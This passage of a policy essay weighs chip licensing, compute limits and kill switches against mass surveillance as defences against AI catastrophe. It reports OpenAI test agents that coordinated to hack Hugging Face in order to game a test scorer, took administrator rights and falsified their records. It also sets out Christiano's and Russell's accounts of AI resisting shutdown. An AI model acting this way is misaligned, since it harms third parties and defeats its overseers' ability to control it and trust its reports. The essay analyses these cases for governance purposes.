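- review regularly which hardware the rules should cover;
- surround every control with legal limits and fair procedures.

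They also discuss arrangements that would require several parties to consent to a risky training run, which would spread the power out.

These safeguards would do a lot to restrain a government that broadly obeys the law, as most governments that run export controls do. They are suited to ordinary regulatory failures, such as an official who asks for too much data or a threshold that has become too low. They are weak against the danger described in *Draconian measures*, because a leader who is dismantling a democracy can also repeal a privacy rule or ignore a court.

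Physical limits are harder to undo than legal ones. If a chip can only count operations, no government order can make it report what its owner is writing, and replacing millions of installed chips takes years. This is a good reason to prefer a simple counter to a processor that can monitor everything, though a counter does not reduce the issuer's power.

### Would a "right to compute" rule out a chip licence?

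Some American legislators want to protect computing as a right. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. According to the *Legislative findings* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources.

The code's section *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government restriction on owning or using these resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to restrictions on constitutional rights. An earlier draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) accepted only interests in public health or safety, but the final law has no such limit.

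The code's *Definitions* (2025) are broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, networks and cryptography, and a permit requirement counts as a government action. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Examples of such interests include dealing with fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres.

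Supporters of a right to compute value it for putting the burden of proof on the government. In his testimony *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* (2026), Jake Morabito of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for the states, told New Hampshire legislators that the government would have to justify a new restriction before it took effect. He said this approach makes agencies focus on "tangible, proven threats". Agencies would find it hard to present a catastrophe that has never happened as a proven threat.

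The idea has had mixed success elsewhere. New Hampshire's House passed its bill in March 2026 after a committee backed it 15 to 0. The Senate sent the bill to interim study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's record for *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, by a supporter of these laws, describes further bills before the Ohio and South Carolina legislatures in early 2026.

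Critics object that the laws mainly protect companies. A legislature can later override an ordinary statute it has passed, so the statute gives citizens little protection against that legislature. It can restrain state agencies and local councils, but the owners who most need protection from those are businesses that want to build data centres. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports that ALEC's model law covers cloud computing and data-centre infrastructure.

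New Hampshire also considered a constitutional amendment, which would have protected individuals against the legislature as well. The House rejected it by voice vote in January 2026 (LegiScan, *Relating to the right to compute*, 2026). The criticism is fair about who benefits most, but Montana's law also covers home computers and could help someone whose town tried to restrict what they run on one.

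A federal chip licence would not have to pass Montana's test, because the law binds only state and local government. A licence introduced by Montana itself would have to pass it. Preventing mass deaths would easily count as an interest of the highest order, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would keep the rule narrow. Montana would find it much harder to show that the licence was necessary, because a developer could move the training run to Idaho, and the state would then be restricting its own residents without preventing the catastrophe.

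The same standard would be easier for a national government to meet, and easier still for a group of governments that covered most of the world's chips. But both would have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as a register without a shut-off, would not be enough.

Montana's law would be less of an obstacle to the Panopticon than to hardware control. It protects people against restrictions on owning and using computers, and a camera that records someone at a keyboard doesn't restrict either. Opponents of the cameras would have to rely on other laws, such as constitutional limits on searches.

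### The chips that would do the watching

Surveillance on Bostrom's scale would itself need enormous numbers of AI chips, since people could not watch all the video. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose that software examines one frame a second from each person's tag, using a small model with a billion parameters that converts each frame into 250 tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, each person takes

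2 × 10^9 × 250 = 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could then watch 800 people. A country of 50 million would need 62,500 chips, and the whole world about 10 million. These inputs are illustrative, and a system that also processed sound and footage from several cameras would need more chips.

Governments already use such chips to watch people. In 2020 the New York Times reported that a computing centre in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities closely monitor the Uyghur population, used Intel and Nvidia chips to analyse surveillance video. Export controls can make such a system more expensive to build. A domestic licence that exempted the police and intelligence agencies would not prevent one, and would leave them with computing power that their critics could not match. Buterin's pause, if it really had no exemptions, would stop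 the monitoring in the same week as everything else the pause covered.

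## Which AI catastrophes could hardware control prevent?

The case for choosing chip control over surveillance rests on the assumption that chip control would protect people from dangerous AI equally well. Whether that is true depends on who or what causes the catastrophe.

| Route to catastrophe | What chip control would stop | What surveillance of individuals would stop | What could get past both |
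| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unlicensed group trains a dangerous model | Most large training runs | The plot, if an officer recognises it | A small training run that looks like ordinary work |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Nothing, once the weights are public | Most misuse, if officers watch everyone's screens | One attacker whom they miss |
| Someone misuses a model through a company's service | Very little, as the company has its licence | Misuse that shows in the requests or in what the user does next | Requests that look harmless |
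| A licensed developer loses control of its own system | The largest systems, if there is a cap on compute | Nothing, because no person is plotting | An accident with a system below the cap |
| A state builds or uses a dangerous system deliberately | Projects in states that have to import chips | Nothing, because the state runs the surveillance | A state with enough chips of its own |

### When a private person or group is behind the attack

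Chip control works best against a group that wants to train a large model in secret. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. The group would have to buy or rent the chips and run them for most of a year without a seller, cloud company or electricity supplier becoming suspicious. The Panopticon might catch the group too, but its officers would have to recognise a crime in footage of people typing code, which looks much the same whether the model is for designing medicines or weapons.

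Surveillance would work better than chip control once a model's weights are public. An attacker may be using a desktop computer that no chip register covers, but a camera around his neck would still record what he asks the model and what he does with the answer. Chip control could help only before then, if a government licensed the developer on the condition that it keep the weights private. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly other developers publish equally good models.

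If the attacker uses a company's online service, the company can detect the misuse more easily than a chip regulator can. Measuring computation can't reveal it, because an answer about a pathogen takes as much computing as a harmless answer of the same length. The company can read the requests, refuse them, and reserve its most dangerous functions for vetted users. This is still surveillance of customers, but it covers only what they type into one service, far less than a freedom tag would record.

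### When a state is behind it

Watching individuals offers no protection against a state that means harm, because the state would be doing the watching. Export controls can slow a state that has to import its chips, but they can't stop one that makes its own or already has enough. The United States has also approved large chip sales to Chinese buyers.

Nuclear history is not encouraging on this point. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Spies helped, but Bostrom says the Soviet project would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

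Spies could save a state more work with AI, because a stolen model is ready to use. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and board member of the OpenAI Foundation, worries that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there would be "a good chance" that it would leak or be stolen (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The thief would still need chips to run many copies, so export controls could limit how much a state gained from the theft, even though they couldn't prevent it.

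### What happened in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet.

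OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 server units in the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

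Nobody had told the agents to do this. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test, and METR found that they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The attack was unnecessary because they had already worked out answers that METR thinks would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

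Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were not acting with malicious intent. That fits METR's account of the models' motive, but METR also found that some agents joined the attack after recognising, in their written reasoning, that it was outside their assigned task. So the incident was not simply a misunderstanding of the instructions.

OpenAI gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
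- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and made some repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, and on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
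- On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert. By the next day it had connected its agents with the break-in and begun shutting the test down.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the main model involved.

METR did not check OpenAI's report, so we have only the company's word for these dates. They are unflattering to OpenAI, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

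### Would a licence, a meter or an off switch have changed the outcome?

The agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment, so requiring a licence to use the chips would have made no difference by itself. A limit on the size of training runs would not have helped much either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, so a limit low enough to prevent one would probably have ruled out the other. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which couldn't be detected by counting the operations used in training.

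A meter would have recorded a lot of computing while OpenAI was deliberately running a large test. If there were 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them, and the total would not have distinguished them from the rest.

The attackers may not have needed many chips. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, an agent that processes 50 tokens a second uses

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 50 = 7 × 10^12 FLOP per second

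One chip could then run 57 agents, and 13 chips could run all 700. OpenAI's models may be much larger, and chips are usually less efficient than this when they generate text. But even if each agent needed a hundred times as much computing, about 1,200 chips would be enough, far below the 5,000-chip threshold for Heim's suggested registry.

An off switch would have stopped the attack if someone had used it in time. OpenAI could have stopped its own tests, but on 27 June its staff saw no need to, and by the time it acted the attack had been over for a week. A government with a switch would have been no quicker unless it knew more than OpenAI did. Some designs are also slow to take effect. If chips run on monthly permits and the issuer can only refuse to renew them, the chips would take about 15 days on average to stop.

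A switch built into the hardware has one advantage over a stop command in software, which may not work if agents control the software that starts and stops jobs. A chip whose permit has run out would stop anyway, provided that the agents could not forge a new one. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and the company later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

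Stopping one model is also harder than stopping everything. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A hardware switch that cut power to whole groups of chips would have stopped that version, but it would also have stopped a great deal of unrelated work.

The conditions attached to a licence could have mattered more than the licence itself. Suppose the government had required OpenAI to report any escape from a test environment within a day, and to suspend similar tests until outsiders had reviewed the incident. If OpenAI had obeyed, the rule would have stopped the tests by 5 July at the latest, six days before agents began to compromise Hugging Face. The threat of losing its chips would have given the company a strong reason to comply.

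### Why policing people fails against an autonomous agent

If every OpenAI employee had worn one of Bostrom's surveillance tags, the cameras would have shown engineers running a hacking test, which was their job, so his freedom officers would have had nobody to arrest. The officers could have noticed carelessness, but only if they understood the test better than the people running it.

In arguing for policing, Bostrom assumes a "recognizably human" distribution of motives, in which very few people would try to destroy civilisation. An AI agent that attacks a company to get a better test score doesn't fit that assumption.

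Bostrom estimated the apocalyptic residual at about one person in a million, whereas about 58 per cent of the agents that used the main message board joined the attack. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because breaking into a company is much less serious than destroying civilisation. But copies of one model share the same training, and these agents could pass ideas to one another within hours. A police force that expects rare, isolated attackers would be badly prepared for hundreds that start acting together.

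The nearest equivalent of policing would be to monitor the agents themselves. OpenAI judged afterwards that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but the agents in the test ran without them. If OpenAI is right, this kind of monitoring would have done more than either a chip licence or a freedom tag. It would also not have intruded on the public's privacy, since the agents were working on an internal test. Monitoring agents that handle customers' documents could.

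The agents must also be unable to alter the records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, because some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command.

### Christiano's argument that shutting AI down is hard

Christiano discussed the Hugging Face incident in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In such a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. According to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin's transcript, he thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition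 to take over completely.

Agents with that ambition would have ways to resist a shutdown, according to the lectures. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies, play people with conflicting goals against each other, and create confusion about what was happening. If a government ordered a shutdown, people might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government or technology company was abusing AI. That confusion would make it harder for officials to get the public support they would need for such a disruptive order.

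They might also get little warning. Christiano said that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour, so a system that behaves well in tests may not behave well afterwards. He also said that AI could go from having moderate effects to superhuman ability in only a few months. Competition would then make it hard to stop. He considers it particularly dangerous if an adversary already has the technology when the United States decides that further development is unsafe.

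Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, adds that a shutdown might do more harm than people could accept. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagines AI systems that take over the internet to protect themselves. Shutting the internet down could cost tens of trillions of dollars and possibly kill millions of people as supply chains collapsed. Countries that depended on AI for food deliveries or hospital care would face a similar choice about whether to shut down their data centres.

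A chip-level switch could stop the machines after someone gave the order, but most of Christiano's reasons concern whether anyone would give it. The switch's design could help with that too, depending on what happens when people can't agree. If chips run until a government orders them off, the AI keeps running while people are confused. With Buterin's weekly signatures, the chips stop unless all three institutions agree to continue, so a deadlock would shut them down. Russell's point then becomes more important, because the institutions would be under enormous pressure to sign. An AI system could apply some of that pressure itself, or try to steal the signing keys.

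Christiano says his probabilities are personal judgements. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) cites Gizmodo for his September estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, which were 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. By November, in the podcast that thezvi quotes, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1. In the lectures he said that developing AI as fast as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip, though he hopes the real figure is much lower because developers will be more careful. His reasons for thinking a shutdown difficult don't depend on these figures, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could still worry that nobody had a workable way to stop.

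### The case for limiting total compute

Christiano wants AI companies to slow down immediately by "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" until better safeguards exist. Companies could do that without hardware control, but a government enforcing such a pause could limit how much compute anyone may use for training and the total number of AI chips. The strongest argument for these limits is that they would reduce the danger even if nobody could tell which systems were dangerous.

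A limit on compute applies to every model, whatever its test results. This matters because tests may not be reliable. A licensing system that relies on them can approve a model that behaves well only during testing.

Limiting the number of chips also limits how many agents can run at once. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that within four years there could be billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything. By the figures above for the 70-billion-parameter model, a billion agents would need about 17.5 million chips, and one million chips could run only 57 million agents. That is still an enormous number, but it would be easier to deal with than a billion, and larger models would reduce it further.

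The limit could also slow AI research. Christiano fears that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors, as they recently sped up mathematics. He said AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. According to BetaKit, he considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more dependent on compute, because researchers have to run experiments as well as think. With fewer chips, they could run fewer experiments, however many automated researchers were available to suggest them.

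Rival countries would also find a limit on chips easier to check than a promise to be careful. Christiano blames much of the AI race on the belief that "if I don't do this, someone else will". Counting chips could give each side less reason to rush by making large-scale cheating harder to hide, though it can't prove that nobody is cheating.

The limit would not have prevented the July break-in, which may have needed very few chips. It would make such accidents less damaging but no less frequent. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that incidents of this kind have so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might cause irreversible ones. If he is right, delaying those systems would be valuable even if today's systems keep escaping from their test environments.

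A hardware limit would have to come early enough to work, and Christiano thinks the means of slowing AI development may already be inadequate. The limit also wouldn't stop training methods from improving, so a government would have to keep lowering it. thezvi summarises Christiano's proposal as a pause in "frontier AI algorithmic progress", which a government can't enforce by counting chips.

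## How fast is hardware control becoming less effective?

A compute limit that keeps people from getting a dangerous model today may not do so in three years. By then they may need fewer chips to train the same model, or they may be able to download one that is just as good. Some may also have chips that the controls were meant to deny them.

Governments could reverse some of these changes but not others. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates how hard it would be to undo fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He thinks it would be difficult to track down chips that had spread widely, and "almost impossible" to reverse progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. Nobody can remove a training method from public knowledge or delete every copy of a released model.

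### Training the same model with fewer chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when researchers design better networks, improve the training data, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). They usually express the gain as a factor, *g*, by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If *g* is 3, a capability that takes 9,000 chips today will take 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after.

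Well-known estimates of *g* run from about 3 to about 60. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which examined 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *g* about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses the later training that has made recent models much better at reasoning.

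Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, like this:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the estimate of *k* was 0.168. A developer who only wanted last year's capability could therefore cut compute by a factor of

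e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Almost everything depends on *k*, and only three families of Llama models, twelve models in all, had enough data to estimate it. One family alone gives a *k* of 4, and another gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of twelve capability levels, it fits a line through the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Across the twelve lines, the compute needed falls by a median factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives 57, which the post rounds to 60.

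That average of 60 depends heavily on one level, where compute fell at a rate of 30,000 times a year over about seven months. Without that level, and with the other weights unchanged, the average is about 25. The post also expresses little confidence in the figure of 60, and forecasts about 20 for the coming year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measures catching up, meaning how much compute a latecomer needs to reproduce an existing capability. The latecomer may use any shortcut, including distillation from the first model with that capability. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models because they are studying how capability depends on the compute in a model's own training run. When they tried a method close to MIRI's in an appendix, the median was about 10.

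The choice of starting point matters too. A table published by the research organisation Epoch AI puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scores about as well as two American models from the previous summer, OpenAI's GPT-5 (roughly 6.6 × 10^25) and xAI's Grok 4 (roughly 5 × 10^26). So the same model represents an 11-fold saving on GPT-5 or an 86-fold saving on Grok 4, both within about half a year. (Epoch marks the figures for the two American models as speculative.)

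A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that wasteful models of this kind explained the whole result. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The median was still 16× per year, though the average fell to 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's prediction for the following year came to about 13× on the same measure.

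For hardware control, catching up is the better measure, because a group that wants a dangerous model will use any shortcut available. A figure of 3 is therefore probably too low to plan on. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 paper and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, gives a best guess for *g* of about 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He warns that he might give a different answer on another day.

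### How long until a home computer is enough?

Suppose that a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have probably passed that level. Suppose also that a strong home computer sustains 10^14 operations a second, a quarter of the speed of the AI chip in the earlier examples. Over a year it performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, so the model needs about 32,000 times too much compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the gap closes after

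*t* = ln(32,000) / ln(*g*) years

The table gives the result for each rate, along with two variations. The first replaces the home computer with 100 AI chips, which a small company could rent. The second assumes that the home computer also improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that compute per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, so *g* becomes 1.5 × *g* for someone who spends the same amount on a newer machine.

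| Compute needed falls each year by | Years until 100 AI chips are enough | Years until today's home computer is enough | Years until a new home computer is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 4.0 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| 6 times | 2.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 16 times | 1.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

These are the times until somebody could start the training run, which would then take a year. They also ignore memory limits, which could delay a home user further. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs over a terabyte, while running a compressed copy takes 35 gigabytes. A more efficient model would probably be smaller and so need less memory.

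Cheaper chips make much less difference than better algorithms. They bring the date forward by about a year if algorithms improve 6-fold a year, and by less than three months if algorithms improve 60-fold a year.

The introduction to the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* put training on a home computer "a decade or two" away. The calculation gives nearly a decade at the slowest rate and less at faster ones. Heim thought chip controls might gain 10, 20 or 30 years, partly because the factors that lower the compute requirement had been growing more slowly than the compute available for training. Newer estimates of *g* make that look optimistic, at least for a capability that already exists.

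They also leave little time to build better controls. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would not be in wide use until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. At a rate of 6 times a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP at the beginning of 2027 would be within reach of a home computer by late 2032. The meters would probably arrive too late for that capability, though they could still help with newer and larger models.

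### Why the fastest rates may not last

The computation needed to train a model would have to keep falling 60-fold a year for two and a half years to bring a 10^26-operation model within reach of a home computer. MIRI's data cover only two and a half years, during which developers switched to models that reason at length before they answer. That switch, which can't be repeated, made training look much more efficient because it moved part of the computation from training to use.

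The savings from distillation are also hard to repeat. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho mentions, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. That is a 33-fold saving, but someone had to train the larger model first. Distilling the small model again would not save another factor of 33, because at some point a model is too small to retain the larger model's capabilities.

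Some of the measured progress may not be real. Developers train new models with current tests in mind, so a recent small model can match an older large one on the tests and still be worse at other work, which is what an attacker needs it for.

Efficiency gains may be smaller for small training runs than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a reduction of over 20,000 times. If this is typical, large developers have gained most from better algorithms, and somebody with a home computer will gain much less than the headline rates suggest.

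The 2024 paper looked for this effect in its data and found it negligible. The newer experiments are more direct, but they stop at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure of 20,000 comes from extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude. Ho gives the result considerable weight but doesn't consider it settled.

If large training runs do gain most from better algorithms, limiting compute would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of models, which would partly help hardware control stay effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws this conclusion about regulatory restrictions. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers facing a lasting shortage of compute might instead learn to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A strict limit could then shorten the time until a home computer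 is enough to train a dangerous model.

AI systems that do research themselves might make hardware control lose effectiveness even faster. Barnett thinks that any attempt to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to limit research as well as chips, which would mean keeping track of researchers.

The rate will probably be high for the next year or two and lower after that. If the requirement fell 16-fold a year for two years and then 4-fold a year, today's home computer would meet it after about five and a half years. This isn't a forecast, but it shows that the time could be short even if the rate drops considerably.

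### Rising efficiency helps both the laggards and the leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. More people can afford to reach a given capability (the access effect), and everyone can reach a higher capability with the compute they already have (the performance effect). The largest developers have the most compute, so they reach each new capability first and others reach it later.

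Suppose that a leading company reaches some capability with 10^26 FLOP, and that a much smaller organisation can afford only 10^24. If *g* is 6, the smaller organisation catches up after 2.6 years. By then, the same efficiency gains let the leader do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 10^28 at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the leader would also be using about 60 times as much compute after 2.6 years. Together, the two factors would in effect give it about 6,000 times as much compute as when it first reached the capability.

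A licence for the largest training runs would therefore cover the capability when it first appeared, but not 2.6 years later, when the smaller organisation trained its own version. Lowering the threshold would keep the capability covered, but would mean regulating many more people. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6 each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall below 5 × 10^23 within three years to keep covering the same capability.

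How much this matters depends on the danger. Hacking depends partly on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's, so defenders who keep much better models may cope even when many people have old ones. But a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen would still be about as dangerous three years after it first appeared, unless governments had built defences in the meantime.

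### Published models make training unnecessary

Everything so far assumes that people have to train the model themselves. With an open-weight model, they only have to run it. According to Barnett, the best of these models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an external hard drive.

Open-weight models gain new capabilities later than private ones. Since January 2026 the average lag has been four months, according to Epoch AI, which scores models on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points, so open-weight models may have fallen slightly further behind, though a difference of one month could easily be noise.

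The best measurements for hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best private models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a private model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

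AISI warns that the result doesn't show whether open models will soon match the big jumps that two private models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In the October entry of *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI estimates that a newer model, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months in hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened again.

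The best open-weight models generally need several AI chips to run well. In its most recent estimate, from August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for the consumer graphics card in a gaming computer matched the best models in the world "within a year or less". That is much shorter than the 2.5 to 9.4 years in the table above, so publication is by far the fastest way for a capability to reach people's homes.

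Compute thresholds also cover these models poorly. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the 10^25 at which the European Union's extra duties begin. GPT-4 is far weaker than any of them but used about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, so a threshold that governments chose with GPT-4 in mind would have missed these newer models.

Developers decide whether to publish their models' weights, whereas the progress of algorithms isn't any one party's decision. If every leading developer kept its weights private and secure, the lag would again be the time it takes to train an equivalent model. But the companies behind these open models are mostly Chinese, so the United States can't use licences to forbid them to publish and can only influence what chips they have.

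### Running a model for longer

People can also get more out of a trained model by using more compute on each task, which lets the model reason for longer, make more attempts, and check its own work. Developers call this inference scaling. It weakens any rule based only on training compute, because a model that seems harmless when run with little compute may be dangerous when run with a lot.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's measurement of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex handles hacking tasks. The model could handle tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Five times the compute therefore more than tripled the length of task the same model could manage.

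The extra compute needn't come from a data centre. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at its simulated network attack. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples processed that many, it would need

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

which is at best just under ten hours on one AI chip or 39 hours on the home computer. At commercial prices, AISI estimated the cost of such a run at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, while two of Anthropic's private models cost about $85. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

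Existing chips are also getting better at running AI agents. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Agent capacity per unit of computing capacity therefore grew about 1.8 times, so a register that recorded only the number of chips and their nominal speed would understate how much agents could do with them.

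Barnett sees one limit. If a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference, only somebody with a large cluster can make it dangerous, and governments may already be monitoring large clusters. This could well hold for a thousand agents that run for months, but monitoring large clusters doesn't help against a single attack that costs less than a plane ticket.

### Training across many sites

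Large training runs have mostly taken place in one data centre or a few, because the chips exchange so much data. Researchers are working on methods that need less communication, so that smaller groups of chips in different places can train one model together. Barnett lists recent papers on these methods from leading AI companies and smaller organisations. The companies have ordinary reasons to want them, such as training one model across data centres in several cities.

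Someone who trains a 10^26 FLOP model across fifty sites still has to own or rent about as many chips as they would at one site, and probably more, because distributed training is somewhat less efficient. Controls on sales and customers can therefore still work, but rules that apply only to large clusters become weaker. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the permitted cluster size, and says that a smaller size would make chip tracking more intrusive.

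He describes a trend but gives no rate, so the calculation above can't include distributed training. For now, distributed training probably matters less than published weights, which remove the need for large-scale training.

### More chips in more hands

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October entry in Epoch's *Data Insights*. If a fixed share of those chips goes missing, the missing computing power grows just as fast. Barnett similarly argues that governments could know where the vast majority of chips are and still fail, because the rest might be enough for one large training run.

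Smugglers may already have moved that many chips. Epoch reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade figures can have innocent causes. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which together could perform 10^26 operations in 36 days. The chips are presumably spread among many buyers, none of whom could do this alone.

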